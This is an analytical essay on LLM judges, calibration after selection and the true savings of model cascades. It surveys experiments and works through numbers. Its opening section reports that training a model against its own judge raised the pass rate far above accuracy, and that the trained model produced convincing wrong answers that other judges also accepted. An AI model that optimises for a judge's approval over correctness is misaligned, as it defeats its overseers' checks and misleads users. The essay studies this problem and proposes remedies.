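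Zhou demonstrated this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem and graded them itself, without a reference. Zhou then trained the model with direct preference optimization, a standard method, to make passing answers more likely relative to failing ones. After two rounds, Zhou compared the model's answers to 1,319 other problems with the official solutions, which neither the model nor the judge had seen. The pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct final answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, had therefore caused the inflation.

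The judge's error rates before training help explain this result. It passed 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, but only 21% of all answers were correct. About 72% of the answers that passed were therefore wrong, as were about 97% of those that failed. Most training pairs probably contained two wrong answers, one the judge had accepted and one it had rejected. Training on such pairs can make the model's answers more convincing, but it doesn't improve the model's arithmetic.

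Training also invalidates earlier measurements of the judge's error rates. If a team used those rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula after training, the 94% pass rate would give an estimated accuracy of 92%. The team would need new labels for the trained model's outputs.

Since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 − θ. Zhou presents this as a bound that experiments could falsify, but it follows from the definitions and would hold for any judge. The experiments show how close training can bring the gap to that limit. With a starting accuracy of 21%, the gap reached 0.74 against a limit of 0.79.

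The accuracy was so low because Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning. When the model was allowed to reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was 0.09 out of a possible 0.16. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model was 89% accurate, the pass rate was four points below the true accuracy. The risk is therefore greatest for models that are often wrong, as they would be on hard tasks.

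Other judges also accepted the new mistakes. The table shows how four judges graded the answers to the same test problems before and after training, in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before | Wrong answers passed after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
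| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of the first three, all must pass | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The evidence of transfer is weakest for Llama, whose pass rate on wrong answers rose by only nine percentage points. Its J fell by more than that because it also failed more correct answers. The panel passed 65% of wrong answers averaged over all three runs, nearly as many as Llama alone, because the three judges tended to accept the same mistakes.

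Training against the whole panel didn't solve the problem either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

This kind of inflation doesn't happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose substantially in only three of five runs. Inflation can also happen without training, for example when a program keeps whichever of several outputs the judge scores highest.

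A judge's feedback can also make outputs worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of instructions the model followed fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling it to revise raised the share to 87%. The share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the user's request but not the specific constraints.

Adding an opponent may change what training rewards, because a debater can win by exposing the other side's mistakes. A model trained against a lone judge has no opponent to do this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to argue against copies of themselves made the judge more accurate.

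### Answering before judging

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge answer the question before it grades. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, it still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first and counted a pass only if the two answers matched. This cut the figure to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the model's answer. A version that hid the model's answer from the judge passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers.

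The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so the ordinary judge must have been accepting many wrong answers to problems it could solve, which is good evidence that it was relying on plausibility. But the judge that answered first may also have been able to reason at greater length. In the Gemma experiment, it could write up to 2,048 tokens and had its reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256, so some of the improvement there may have come from the extra reasoning.

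The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem. If a pass requires matching answers, the judge passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was 7% here. But Zhou's judge had an unusually large advantage. It was 93% accurate, while the model, with its reasoning suppressed, was only about 20% accurate. In practice, a team would let the model reason too, which would remove much of that advantage.

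On questions that the judge gets wrong, this method rejects every correct answer and passes wrong answers that match the judge's own, so J on these questions is at most zero.

Krumdick and colleagues tested a softer version, in which the judge had its own answer as a reference but could accept responses that didn't match it. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses, this reference raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered κ from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest. When judges graded single answers, the results were mixed on questions they had got wrong. Llama 3.3 improved from 0.13 to 0.23, for example, but reached 0.69 with a human reference.

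A stronger judge gets fewer questions wrong, so both problems should shrink. But there may be no judge clearly better than the newest models, which is the case that concerned Dorner and colleagues.

Recent judges still share mistakes on tasks with no single right answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors by Jev, a judge that outputs probabilities instead of text, on a set of health conversations called HealthBench. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent. Wrong labels could explain some of this overlap.

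Answering first is also harder to apply to open-ended tasks. Two good programs can look quite different, so Zhou had judges sketch their own solution before grading a program, without requiring a match. For Qwen3-8B, this removed the gap between pass rate and accuracy on single programs. When the judge picked its favourite of 16 programs, the gap fell only from 0.38 to 0.23. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap when picking from 16 programs rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

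Summaries vary even more than programs. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary as well as the news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article, meaning that many more of its complaints were false. A judge's own summary would probably be no better as a standard. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a grading rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

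*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references help with open-ended tasks if the prompt explains how to use them, for example by asking which of two outputs comes closer to the reference in quality and content. But choosing the better of two outputs is a different task from finding the errors in one.

### When the judge ignores the reference

On questions with a single right answer, a correct reference usually helps a lot. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models with a reference could judge accurately even on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. The reference doesn't have to be written by a person. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct, κ was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references and 0.46 for none. But wrong references lowered κ to 0.21, and of the 40 GPT-4-written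 MT-Bench references the researchers checked, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

A judge may also overrule the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they saw. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points when the replacement was a random name or term of the same type, and by 8 to 22 points when it was a plausible alternative. The judges often rejected an answer that matched the new reference exactly. Accuracy hardly fell when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference didn't contradict what they had learned in training.

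The study concludes that larger models don't solve the problem, and size alone made no consistent difference. But its results suggest that newer reasoning models follow references much better. GPT-5 never lost more than three points, and Qwen-3-30B lost at most 14 points with extended reasoning, compared with up to 49 without it. Better prompts alone didn't fix the problem for GPT-4o. Firmer instructions reduced its largest loss from 49 points to 34, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.

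A judge can be right to overrule a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges detect a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly. Overruling does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is wrong or out of date, which is when a reference would help most. The random replacements probably exaggerate how often judges overrule references, since few real references name someone unrelated to the question.

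### An experiment that could settle the dispute

These studies don't show whether the best current judges still rely on plausibility when they could work out the answer. Zhou's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024.

An experiment could separate correctness from plausibility by varying them independently. Experts would write new questions and prepare convincing and clumsy versions of both a correct and a wrong response to each. Every judge would first answer the questions several times to show which ones it can solve. It would then grade the responses in three ways, with the same token limit each time: without a reference, after writing its own answer, and with a verified reference.

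The most informative test would compare convincing and clumsy wrong answers to questions the judge can solve. If an ordinary judge rejected both equally often, stronger judges would probably fix much of the problem. If it accepted more of the convincing ones, better knowledge alone wouldn't be enough, and the second condition would show whether having the judge answer first helps. If specificity is about 0.80, measuring it to within five percentage points takes around 250 wrong answers of each kind.

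Experts could extend the test to open-ended work by planting known errors in good summaries or reports, so nobody has to decide on a single correct version. Researchers would also need to train a current model against each judge and repeat the measurements on the trained model's outputs, because a judge that rejects the experts' convincing mistakes may still accept the ones that training produces.

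## Does a calibrated score stay calibrated after selection?

Researchers usually check calibration on all the answers a model wrote for a test. In practice, the score is often used on a smaller set, because a program keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each question or a filter removes some answers first. A score that is calibrated on the full set can be badly miscalibrated on the remaining answers, even if the judge that produces it doesn't overrate convincing mistakes.

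### Why the winner's score is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the one with the largest positive or least negative error, and it averages 0.85.

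Luck matters less when the options really differ. If their true values are 1 apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the winning estimate is 0.54 too high. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). The original paper had put the 0.54 at only 0.22.)

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that if we choose the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be below that estimate, unless the chosen option is always the best one. The proof works for any unbiased error. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. Its true value minus its estimate is therefore no greater than the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

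Suppose a model writes 16 outputs whose quality follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A judge's score is the quality plus independent noise with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Because quality and noise have the same distribution, we should expect each to contribute half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25.

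| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Selection helps, since an output picked at random has an average quality of 0. But anyone who reads the winner's score as its quality expects twice the real gain, and the gap between the expected and real gain grows with the number of outputs. The noisy judge needs about 100 outputs to match the quality of 1.77 that a judge with no noise would find among the 16.

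### Shrinking the score first

Halving every score fixes the example. The winner's score becomes 1.25, which is also its expected quality, and the ranking stays the same. More generally, the score should be multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from quality:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

The raw score was unbiased, because outputs of quality 1 get an average score of 1. But it wasn't calibrated, because outputs with a score of 1 have an average quality of only 0.5. The halved score is calibrated, and it stays calibrated when a program picks the output with the highest score. It is already the output's expected quality given its raw score, so learning that it was the highest of 16 gives no further reason to lower it.

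Shrinking scores correctly requires knowing how noisy the judge is. If the noise variance is actually 3, the winner's raw score averages about 3.5. Halving it gives 1.77, but the winner's true quality averages 0.88, so the halved score is still twice too high. Shrinking can also change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 2.0 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, which ranks above a score of 2.5 with a noise variance of 1, which shrinks to 1.25.

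Another remedy is to choose the winner with one score and estimate its quality with a second, independent one. The second score is unbiased for the winner because it isn't used in the selection. Running the same judge twice doesn't give independent scores, because many of its errors repeat. If half the noise variance in the example is the same in both runs, the winner's second score averages 1.87, still 50% higher than its quality.

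A similar problem affects evaluations that split their data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method predicts each person's chance of employment in each city, picks the best assignment and evaluates it with those predictions. Its estimated gains were about 60%. They also prove that large false gains are possible even when the prediction models are accurate, stable and calibrated, and when half of the data is used to choose the assignment and the other half to evaluate it. The second half is only used to train another model, which can make the same errors. New outcomes for the people assigned would help.

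### How large the bias is in practice

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the bias in programs that improve their own instructions. A Qwen model rewrote an instruction several times, tested each version on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The scores came from an answer key, so the bias came from measuring accuracy imprecisely on a small set of questions, not from a judge's errors. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

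They also tested GEPA, a program that evolves instructions and returns the one with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. The implied gain was about twice the real one, as in the best-of-16 example, but the match is partly a coincidence because the factor depends on the noise. On school arithmetic, the scores implied a gain of 6.2 points for an instruction that was 0.9 points worse than the original.

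Shrinking the gains by an estimate of their reliability removed most of the average overstatement in the self-rewriting runs with 16 questions. The average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Testing the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The same bias arises when a team chooses a score threshold based on how well it performs on the test data.

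### Calibration at the very top

A score that is well calibrated over all outputs can still be miscalibrated for the selected ones, because they come from the top of the score range. Suppose scores in the top 1% are 0.5 too high and all the others are perfectly calibrated. The ECE over all outputs is only 0.005. But the highest-scoring of 64 outputs falls in that top 1% about 47% of the time, so its score is about 0.24 too high on average.

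*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) shows that whether more candidates help depends on the kind of noise in their scores. If quality has an upper limit and the noise is normally distributed, the top-scoring candidate keeps getting better as candidates are added. If the noise occasionally produces enormous errors, the top scorer's quality eventually falls back to the average, because an extreme score is then more likely to reflect an extreme error than an excellent output. If bad outputs have noisier scores than good ones, even normally distributed noise can make the top scorer worse than a random choice.

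Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks and found that such failures were rare. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer, and all six were in code generation. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest for the best of two programs and 5.9 points lower for the best of 32. They needed labels to find these cases. Ordinary ranking accuracy and their measure of the top scores were about equally good at predicting where limiting the number of candidates would help.

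### Selection on something other than the score

So far, the program has picked outputs by the score itself. Most real systems also use other rules. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, studied what those rules do to calibration at Microsoft Ads. They divide outputs into groups with similar scores and split the signed gap among the kept outputs into three parts:

gap after selection = Σ p·r + Σ (p′ − p)·r + Σ p′·(r′ − r)

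Here p is a group's share of all outputs and r is its signed gap, accuracy minus mean score; p′ and r′ are the same quantities for the kept outputs. The first sum is the inherited error, which was there before selection. The second is the composition shift, which appears when selection keeps more outputs from groups whose scores were already wrong. The third is the residual shift, which appears when the kept outputs in a group are correct more or less often than the group as a whole.

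Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and a filter keeps 500 of them.

| Score | Answers written | Correct | Answers kept | Kept and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 400 | 310 (77.5%) |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Before filtering, the 0.9 scores are 10 points too high and belong to half of the answers, so the inherited error is −5 points. After filtering, they belong to 80% of the answers, which adds a composition shift of −3 points. The kept answers are also less accurate than their groups were before filtering, by 2.5 points in the 0.9 group and 10 points in the other. Weighted by each group's share of the kept answers, these drops give a residual shift of −4 points. The total is −12 points, which matches the gap between the kept answers' mean score of 0.82 and their accuracy of 70%.

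Recalibrating on all 1,000 answers would change the 0.9 scores to 0.8. This would remove the inherited error and the composition shift, but not the residual shift of −4 points. Removing the residual shift requires labels from the kept answers.

In the best-of-16 example, all of the error comes from composition shift. The raw scores and the qualities both average 0 over all outputs, so there is no inherited error. But high scores are too high and low scores are too low, and selection keeps only high ones. Scores with a correct average over all outputs can therefore still be too high on average after selection.

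If a score is calibrated on all outputs, it stays calibrated on the kept ones exactly when

Cov(Y − S, A | S) = 0

where Y is 1 for a correct output, S is the score and A is 1 for a kept output. In words, among outputs with the same score, the kept ones must be correct as often as the others. This is true of any selection that uses only the score, such as a threshold or a top-ten list. It is also true if the filter uses other information that the score already takes fully into account, or information unrelated to correctness. Calibration can fail when the filter uses anything else that helps predict which outputs are correct.

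### The advertising test

Somani and colleagues tested this on a model that estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search. Filters remove some advertisements, and the rest go to an auction that uses the scores. The relevance labels followed a written rubric and didn't depend on clicks, so they could measure calibration before and after filtering.

In the two regions tested, the ECE was 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points before filtering and 7.84 and 8.09 after, although the model hadn't changed. The table shows the signed gap after filtering, also in percentage points. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

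| Region | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

Nearly all of the gap was residual shift. Among advertisements with similar scores, the filters kept the less relevant ones more often. Somani and colleagues don't identify which rule was responsible, but filters in such a system serve purposes besides checking quality, and some of these may favour less relevant advertisements.

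The remedy was to fit an isotonic calibration on about 500,000 labelled advertisements that had survived filtering in an earlier week. In a 20-day live test, this reduced the ECE before the auction to 314 and 234 basis points, cuts of 60% and 71%. Fewer advertisements then passed the quality threshold, people clicked slightly more often on those they saw, and revenue didn't change significantly.

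The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Somani and colleagues simulated selection on two public datasets, using a second model that had more information than the score. On advertising data from Criteo, favouring items the second model rated highly raised the signed gap by 6.8 points, and favouring those it rated poorly lowered it by 7.7. On KuaiRand, a dataset of short videos, both kinds of selection raised the gap slightly. They conclude that one cannot know in advance which way the gap will shift or whether it will need correcting.

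### What this means for model outputs

The split and the condition apply to any score and any filter, including those used on a language model's answers. The seven-point shift and the 60–71% improvement come from one advertising system, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.60, so 600 are correct. As with model A, the judge from the running example passes 570 correct answers and 160 wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 78% are correct. Of the 270 it rejects, only 30 are correct, or 11%. All 1,000 answers still have a score of 0.60, which is too low for the passed answers that users receive and far too high for the rejected ones that reviewers receive.

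Other filters have the opposite effect. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers were to common questions and 240 of those were correct. If a program starts answering common questions from a stored list, 700 of the model's answers remain, and 360 of them (51%) are correct. The score of 0.60 is now too high, although neither the model nor its way of computing the score has changed.

A team can correct the score by labelling a sample of the answers that reach each destination. Few teams will have 500,000 labels, but with 200 from the passed answers they could estimate the 78% to within about six points. That is enough to detect the shift from 60% but not to fit a detailed curve. They would need new labels whenever the filter or the model changed, especially after training the model against the judge. The correction can also change which outputs pass a later threshold, so Somani and colleagues recommend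 refitting it periodically.

### When selection removes the ranking

Selecting on the score alone preserves calibration, but it can make the score worse at ranking the outputs that remain. Suppose scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. If a program keeps only outputs with scores above 0.8, the remaining scores are still perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC is 0.69. It falls because the remaining scores are closer together, which makes them less useful for telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

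QueryProof, an agent Lee (2026) built for *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, is a more extreme case. It answers business questions by having a language model write database queries. Fixed rules check each query before it runs and the result afterwards. Lee computed a confidence score from the agent's observations during each run, such as problems the checks found. But the agent could return only answers that passed every check, so these observations were nearly identical for all returned answers.

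Most returned answers in the development data got the same score, and isotonic calibration reduced the scores to a constant. Of the 86 answers that had passed the checks, 14 were wrong, so a constant score of 0.84 would be calibrated on them but couldn't distinguish the wrong answers from the correct ones. It also wouldn't stay calibrated on the validation data, where 8 of 24 passed answers were wrong (67% accuracy).

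Lee replaced the score with a regression that also used features that still varied, such as query length and the number of tables joined. On 37 returned answers in the final test, the new score was worse at both calibration and ranking. Its ECE was 0.337, compared with 0.189 for the old score. Lee measured ranking by accepting answers from the most to the least confident and averaging the error rate along the way. This average was 0.164 for the old score and 0.436 for the new one, while a random order would give about 0.35. The old score therefore ranked these answers better than chance, even though it had been nearly constant in development. However, 37 answers are too few to say how well it ranks.

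The new score probably failed because Lee had fitted it only on questions that the database could answer. The final test had 40 such questions, and the agent answered 24 of them, all correctly. All 13 of its mistakes were answers to other questions, where it should have asked for clarification or declined to answer.

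## How much is saved once errors and overheads are counted?

Teams use confidence scores mainly to save money or reviewers' time. They estimate the saving by comparing how much they would spend escalating only the low-scoring outputs with how much they would spend escalating every output.

Suppose a call to a small model costs 1 unit and a call to a large model costs γ units. The small model answers every query, and the program escalates a share r of them to the large one. Researchers call this arrangement a cascade. Its average cost is 1 + rγ per query, compared with γ for using the large model every time, so

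saving = 1 − r − 1/γ

With γ = 20 and r = 30%, the average cost is 7 units instead of 20, a saving of 65%. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so a program could save 95% by accepting every answer from the small model, including the wrong ones.

### The case for large savings

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported the best-known saving. Its system learned which models to use for which queries, and matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost. That maximum depended on the prices of the time, when some models cost about 100 times as much as others. With a price gap of 100, a two-model cascade saves 98% only if it escalates no more than 1% of queries to the expensive model.

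*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) tests a cascade in which several small models answer each query and a program measures how similar the answers are in meaning. If they are similar enough, the program returns the answer most like the others. Otherwise it calls Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows the quality of the cascade's answers when it used 40% as much computation as the large model, counting all the small models. Each task has its own quality measure.

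| Task | Cascade | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.827 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.261 | 0.267 |
| French-to-English translation (WMT) | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.750 | 0.807 |

The cascade roughly matched the large model on three tasks but did worse on trivia, where the models had to answer from memory. For each task, Soiffer and colleagues chose the combination of small models that did best on that task, so the results in the table are probably slightly inflated.

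*AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Walmart has used regularly since 2024. Its three models, of increasing size, were trained to rate how relevant a product is to a search. The researchers calibrated each model's confidence on 50,000 human-labelled examples and measured accuracy on another 50,000. Depending on the thresholds, the cascade cost 39.8% to 50.1% less than running the largest model on everything. Its accuracy was 88.9% to 89.1%, compared with 88.9% for the largest model alone. The smallest model gave the final rating in about three quarters of the cases, and 91% of those ratings were correct.

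This saving leaves out the cost of the calibration labels. At the $0.50 that the team pays per label, 50,000 labels cost $25,000, and the team refits the calibration every quarter. That is a small amount for a system that has produced more than 150 million ratings, but it could exceed the whole saving for a smaller one. Without calibration, the cascade cost about the same and was 0.9 points less accurate. (The 1.2 million training labels don't count against the cascade, because the largest model would need them anyway.)

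### Paying for the signal

The formula above charges for one small-model call per query, but semantic entropy needs several. If a program draws k answers from the small model before deciding, the average cost is k + rγ, as Pishehvar and colleagues point out. This is less than γ only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples and a 30% escalation rate, the cascade saves anything only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as the small one. At γ = 20, the saving in the earlier example drops from 65% to 20%. Escalating less often increases the saving only up to a limit, because the program still generates ten samples for every query.

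Pishehvar and colleagues tested a cascade on the GSM8K arithmetic problems using two Gemma 3 models, one about 12 times as large as the other. They used size as a rough proxy for cost, with one call to the small model as the unit. With ten samples from the small model per question and 56% of questions escalated, the cascade cost 16.7 units per question, 39% more than sending every question to the large model. Counting the ten samples as a single call would have made the cascade appear to save 36%.

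Drawing fewer samples largely solved the problem. The AUROC for spotting the small model's mistakes was 0.865 with five samples and 0.862 with ten, but fell to 0.791 with three. With five samples and a score that also used token probabilities, escalating 40% of questions cost 9.8 units, 18% less than using the large model alone. Accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 48.4% for the large model. The difference is only six of the 250 questions, and the researchers found this setting using the same questions on which they measured accuracy, so it is safer to treat the two as about equally accurate.

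A program can also avoid sampling by keeping a record of past results. It looks up earlier questions that resemble the new one and checks how the models did on them. This reduced the total to 6.8 units per question, but the AUROC for spotting the small model's mistakes fell to 0.607. Building the record took 3,300 units, which the savings would offset after about 635 questions.

### Failed attempts

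A cheap attempt saves nothing if it fails and someone has to redo the work. Suppose a large model can complete a task for $1 and a small model can attempt it for $0.10. Over ten tasks, using the small model saves 90% if every attempt succeeds. If three attempts fail and the large model has to redo them, the total cost is $4 and the saving is 60%.

*TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents, which make many model calls to complete one task. A router picks a model for each call, and one poor choice can make the whole task fail. To find out which calls need a strong model, the researchers replaced the strong model with cheaper ones, call by call, and checked whether the task still succeeded. They then scored several routers on 970 calls. The table shows how much two of these routers saved under three accounting rules.

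| Accounting rule | ClawRouter | SR-KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible saving, ignoring failures | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| Share of the strongest model's bill, charging for failed calls | 67.7% | 61.8% |
| Share of the strongest model's bill, charging for whole failed tasks | 53.8% | 56.2% |

Under the last rule, a failed task costs what the router spent on it plus the price of redoing it with the strongest model. ClawRouter, which follows fixed rules, then falls behind SR-KNN because it failed 38 of the 40 coding tasks, while SR-KNN failed 10. Failures explain only part of the drop from 89.7% to 53.8%, since the first rule also divides by a smaller amount. SR-KNN also had an advantage because it chose models by looking up similar calls in the same data.

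The researchers also ran routers on 100 real software problems. The last column adds $0.60 for each unsolved problem, which they treat as the price of a hypothetical perfect solver.

| Method | Problems solved | Model costs | Cost including unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained router | 75 | $25.66 | $40.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 for every call | 74 | $54.73 | $70.33 |
| SR-KNN | 75 | $55.61 | $70.61 |
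| Rule-based router | 73 | $172.56 | $188.76 |

The trained router cut model costs by 53%, and total costs by 42% when unsolved problems are included. If an engineer had to fix each unsolved problem at a cost of $10, the saving would be only 12%. The problems came from just two software projects, so the results may not apply to other projects.

The rule-based router cost three times as much as using Opus for everything. One possible reason is that switching models in the middle of a task is expensive. A model that has handled the earlier calls can reread the conversation from a cache at a discount, but a new model has to process it from the beginning. In one example, a call cost 3.7 cents when the router switched to the strongest model, but would have cost 1.0 cent if that model had handled the whole task.

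### Choosing the threshold on the test data

A cascade also looks better than it is when researchers choose its threshold using the test data. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) measured this effect in a cascade that checks whether a document supports a claim. Jev, the judge that returns a probability instead of text, checks each claim first. The program then sends the claims with the least confident verdicts to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The accuracy in the table is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, averaged over 11 datasets with 495 claims in total.

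| Method | Accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, threshold chosen on the same claims | 75.82% | 20.2% | $1.62 |
| Cascade, threshold chosen on other claims | 74.10% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

For the second row, Do Rosario and Atef tried seven thresholds on all 495 claims and kept the most accurate. For the third, they split the claims into five parts, chose the threshold on four and tested it on the fifth. They did this for each part in turn and repeated the whole procedure 200 times. The saving over Astra fell from 82% to 67%, and most of the accuracy advantage disappeared. The sample was too small to identify the best threshold. The two chosen most often were very different, escalating 17% and 65% of claims.

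FrugalGPT and two other well-known cascades avoided this problem by using separate data to choose their rules and to test them (Do Rosario and Atef).

The cascade saves 67% at about the same accuracy as Astra, but there is little evidence that Jev's confidence adds anything. Escalating 31% of claims at random cost $2.81 and gave an accuracy of 73.36%, which was statistically indistinguishable from Astra's. Jev and Astra are about equally accurate, so almost any mixture of the two will be about as accurate as either, and the saving comes from using Jev more often. Compared with Jev alone, the cascade costs 61 times as much and is 0.83 points more accurate, a difference well within the margin of error.

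Astra's advantage is that it passes fewer unsupported claims, although the difference from the cascade is only borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests. About 40% of the claims were unsupported, so the cascade passes roughly 20 more of them than Astra for every 1,000 claims it checks. It also saves $6.01. The cascade is therefore worth using instead of Astra only if passing an unsupported claim costs less than about 30 cents, ignoring the supported claims that each wrongly rejects. (Both authors work for a company whose product includes claim checking and which is a paying customer of both models' providers.)

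### When escalation doesn't help

Some estimates assume that escalating a wrong answer fixes it, but the stronger model may get the question wrong too. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, show that the best use of a limited budget is to escalate the queries with the largest

gain = P(strong model is right) − P(weak model's answer is right)

Suppose the weak model has a 20% chance of answering one question correctly and the strong model has a 25% chance. On another question, their chances are 50% and 90%. A score that detects only the weak model's mistakes would send the first question to the strong model before the second, raising the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points instead of 40.

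In the GSM8K test by Pishehvar and colleagues, the small model got 62.8% of the questions wrong, and the large model got only about a third of those right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's mistakes, but 0.734 for detecting the mistakes that escalating to the large model would fix. The second figure fell to 0.648 on another set of 150 questions. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions in a small trial. Looking up the facts would help more there than using a larger model.

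Escalation can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On 8.8% of the GSM8K questions, the small model was right and the large model was wrong. Both were wrong on another 42.8%. A good score can avoid some of the errors that escalation introduces. When the program escalated the 56% of questions with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 48.4% when it always used the large model and 43.5% when it escalated the same number of questions at random. Unlike Jev's confidence, semantic entropy clearly did better than chance at choosing which questions to escalate.

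Noorani and colleagues estimate the gain without labels by comparing the strong model's answers with the weak model's and with each other:

score = P(strong answer differs from weak answer) − P(two strong answers differ)

Suppose the strong model answers X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and the weak model answered Y. The strong model disagrees with the weak one 90% of the time, and two of its own answers differ 18% of the time. The score is the difference between these rates, 0.72. If the strong model instead spread its answers evenly over five options, including Y, both rates would be 80%, so the score would be zero and escalating would only replace one guess with another.

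Calling the strong model repeatedly would defeat the purpose, so Noorani and colleagues train a predictor of these disagreement rates in advance. They also tested the score itself, using extensive sampling to estimate the rates accurately. When the program could escalate at most 40% of queries, it gave better results than knowing the weak model's true chance of being right. But the method treats the strong model's answers as correct, so it can recommend escalation when the strong model is confidently wrong.

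### Scores that only measure difficulty

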